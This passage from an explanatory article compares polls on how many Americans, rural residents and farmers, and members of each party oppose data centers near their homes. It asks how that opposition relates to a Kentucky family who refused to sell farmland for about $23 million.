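|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57% | 35% | 62% |

"Seven in ten" is therefore a high estimate, though not the highest. Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks energy projects, found 75% opposed in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). A careful summary is that roughly two-thirds of Americans with an opinion don't want a data center in their area.

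Opposition to local data centers has grown recently. In March 2025, Change Research found that 51% of voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26% opposed it. The company approached Huddleston and Bare the following month, when their view was probably still in the minority. Opposition had doubled to 52% by December, so most of the change came before the family's story went national.

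### Farmers and Kentuckians

No public poll appears to have covered Kentucky as a whole or asked farmers whether they would sell to a data center. Kainz reported that Max Moran's group had collected more than 500 signatures in Mason County by October 2025. That is about 3% of the county's population, which shows that the group could organise people but not what the rest of the county thought.

Polls of rural people are the nearest substitute, though most rural people don't farm. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a survey of 1,200 Texas voters in which nearly two-thirds of those in rural areas opposed a data center in their community. Heatmap found that opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 percentage points among rural voters nationally. But Gallup found no meaningful difference between rural and urban respondents.

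A University of Illinois survey asked roughly 1,000 adults from the general public to rate their worry about AI's effects on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.17 for electricity costs, 4.77 for overuse of water and 4.56 for the loss of farmland to data centers, according to farmdoc daily (2026). Huddleston's fear for the land is common, but most people seem to worry more about electricity costs.

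### Opposition in both parties

In most polls, majorities of both parties oppose local data centers, with Democrats more opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a pattern similar to Gallup's, except that independents are closer to Republicans.

| Oppose a local data center | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 75% | 74% | 63% |
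| Change Research | 73–76% | Not given | 53–55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 69% | 53% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they feel. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a wider gap in a July Politico poll that asked about a data center within three miles of home. In that poll, 53% of Kamala Harris voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Donald Trump voters. The headline of PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) therefore somewhat exaggerates the agreement.

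Republican opposition is still significant, because the Trump administration has promoted data centers and farmers lean Republican. According to Hoptown Chronicle's *US farmers skew Republican, but many draw the line at data centers*, Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner and a strong Trump supporter, has proposed "agriculture freedom zones" that would use tax incentives to steer data centers away from farmland. In Kentucky, Niemeyer (2026) interviewed Cody Stinnett, 32, for *Local data center battles in Kentucky are contentious*. Stinnett had been a Republican since he could first register, but he planned to become an independent after the May primary, largely because of data centers.

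Democrats seem to have gained more from the issue. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in October, found that 47% of people would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, compared with 36% for a Republican who did.

### Opposing a data center and refusing to sell

Huddleston and Bare gave up about $23 million by refusing to sell. The share of people who would do the same is probably much smaller than the 71% who told a pollster, at no cost, that they oppose a data center.

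The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults in 2026 and found that 65% opposed a local data center. It also asked everyone who didn't support one how large a one-time tax rebate for all local residents would have to be to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of them, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, would have required more than $1 million.

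Huddleston seems to belong with that 18%. The comparison is loose because the researchers asked what payment would win people's political support, and a person who takes a rebate keeps her home. People may also ask for less, or more, when the money is real. Still, the answers suggest that many opponents object to bearing the burdens of a data center without being paid, and that a substantial minority object at almost any price.

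Owners can also oppose a project and still sell land for it. If the twenty Mason County owners had shared the views of Gallup's respondents, about fourteen would have opposed a data center nearby. Only two declined to sign, so at least twelve opponents would have agreed to sell. Some may not have known what the buyer planned to build, and others may have expected the project to go ahead without them.

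Conversely, a farmer may have no objection to data centers and still not want to leave the house she built. Raudabaugh, who refused for the sake of his own farms, acknowledged that other families couldn't turn down that much money.
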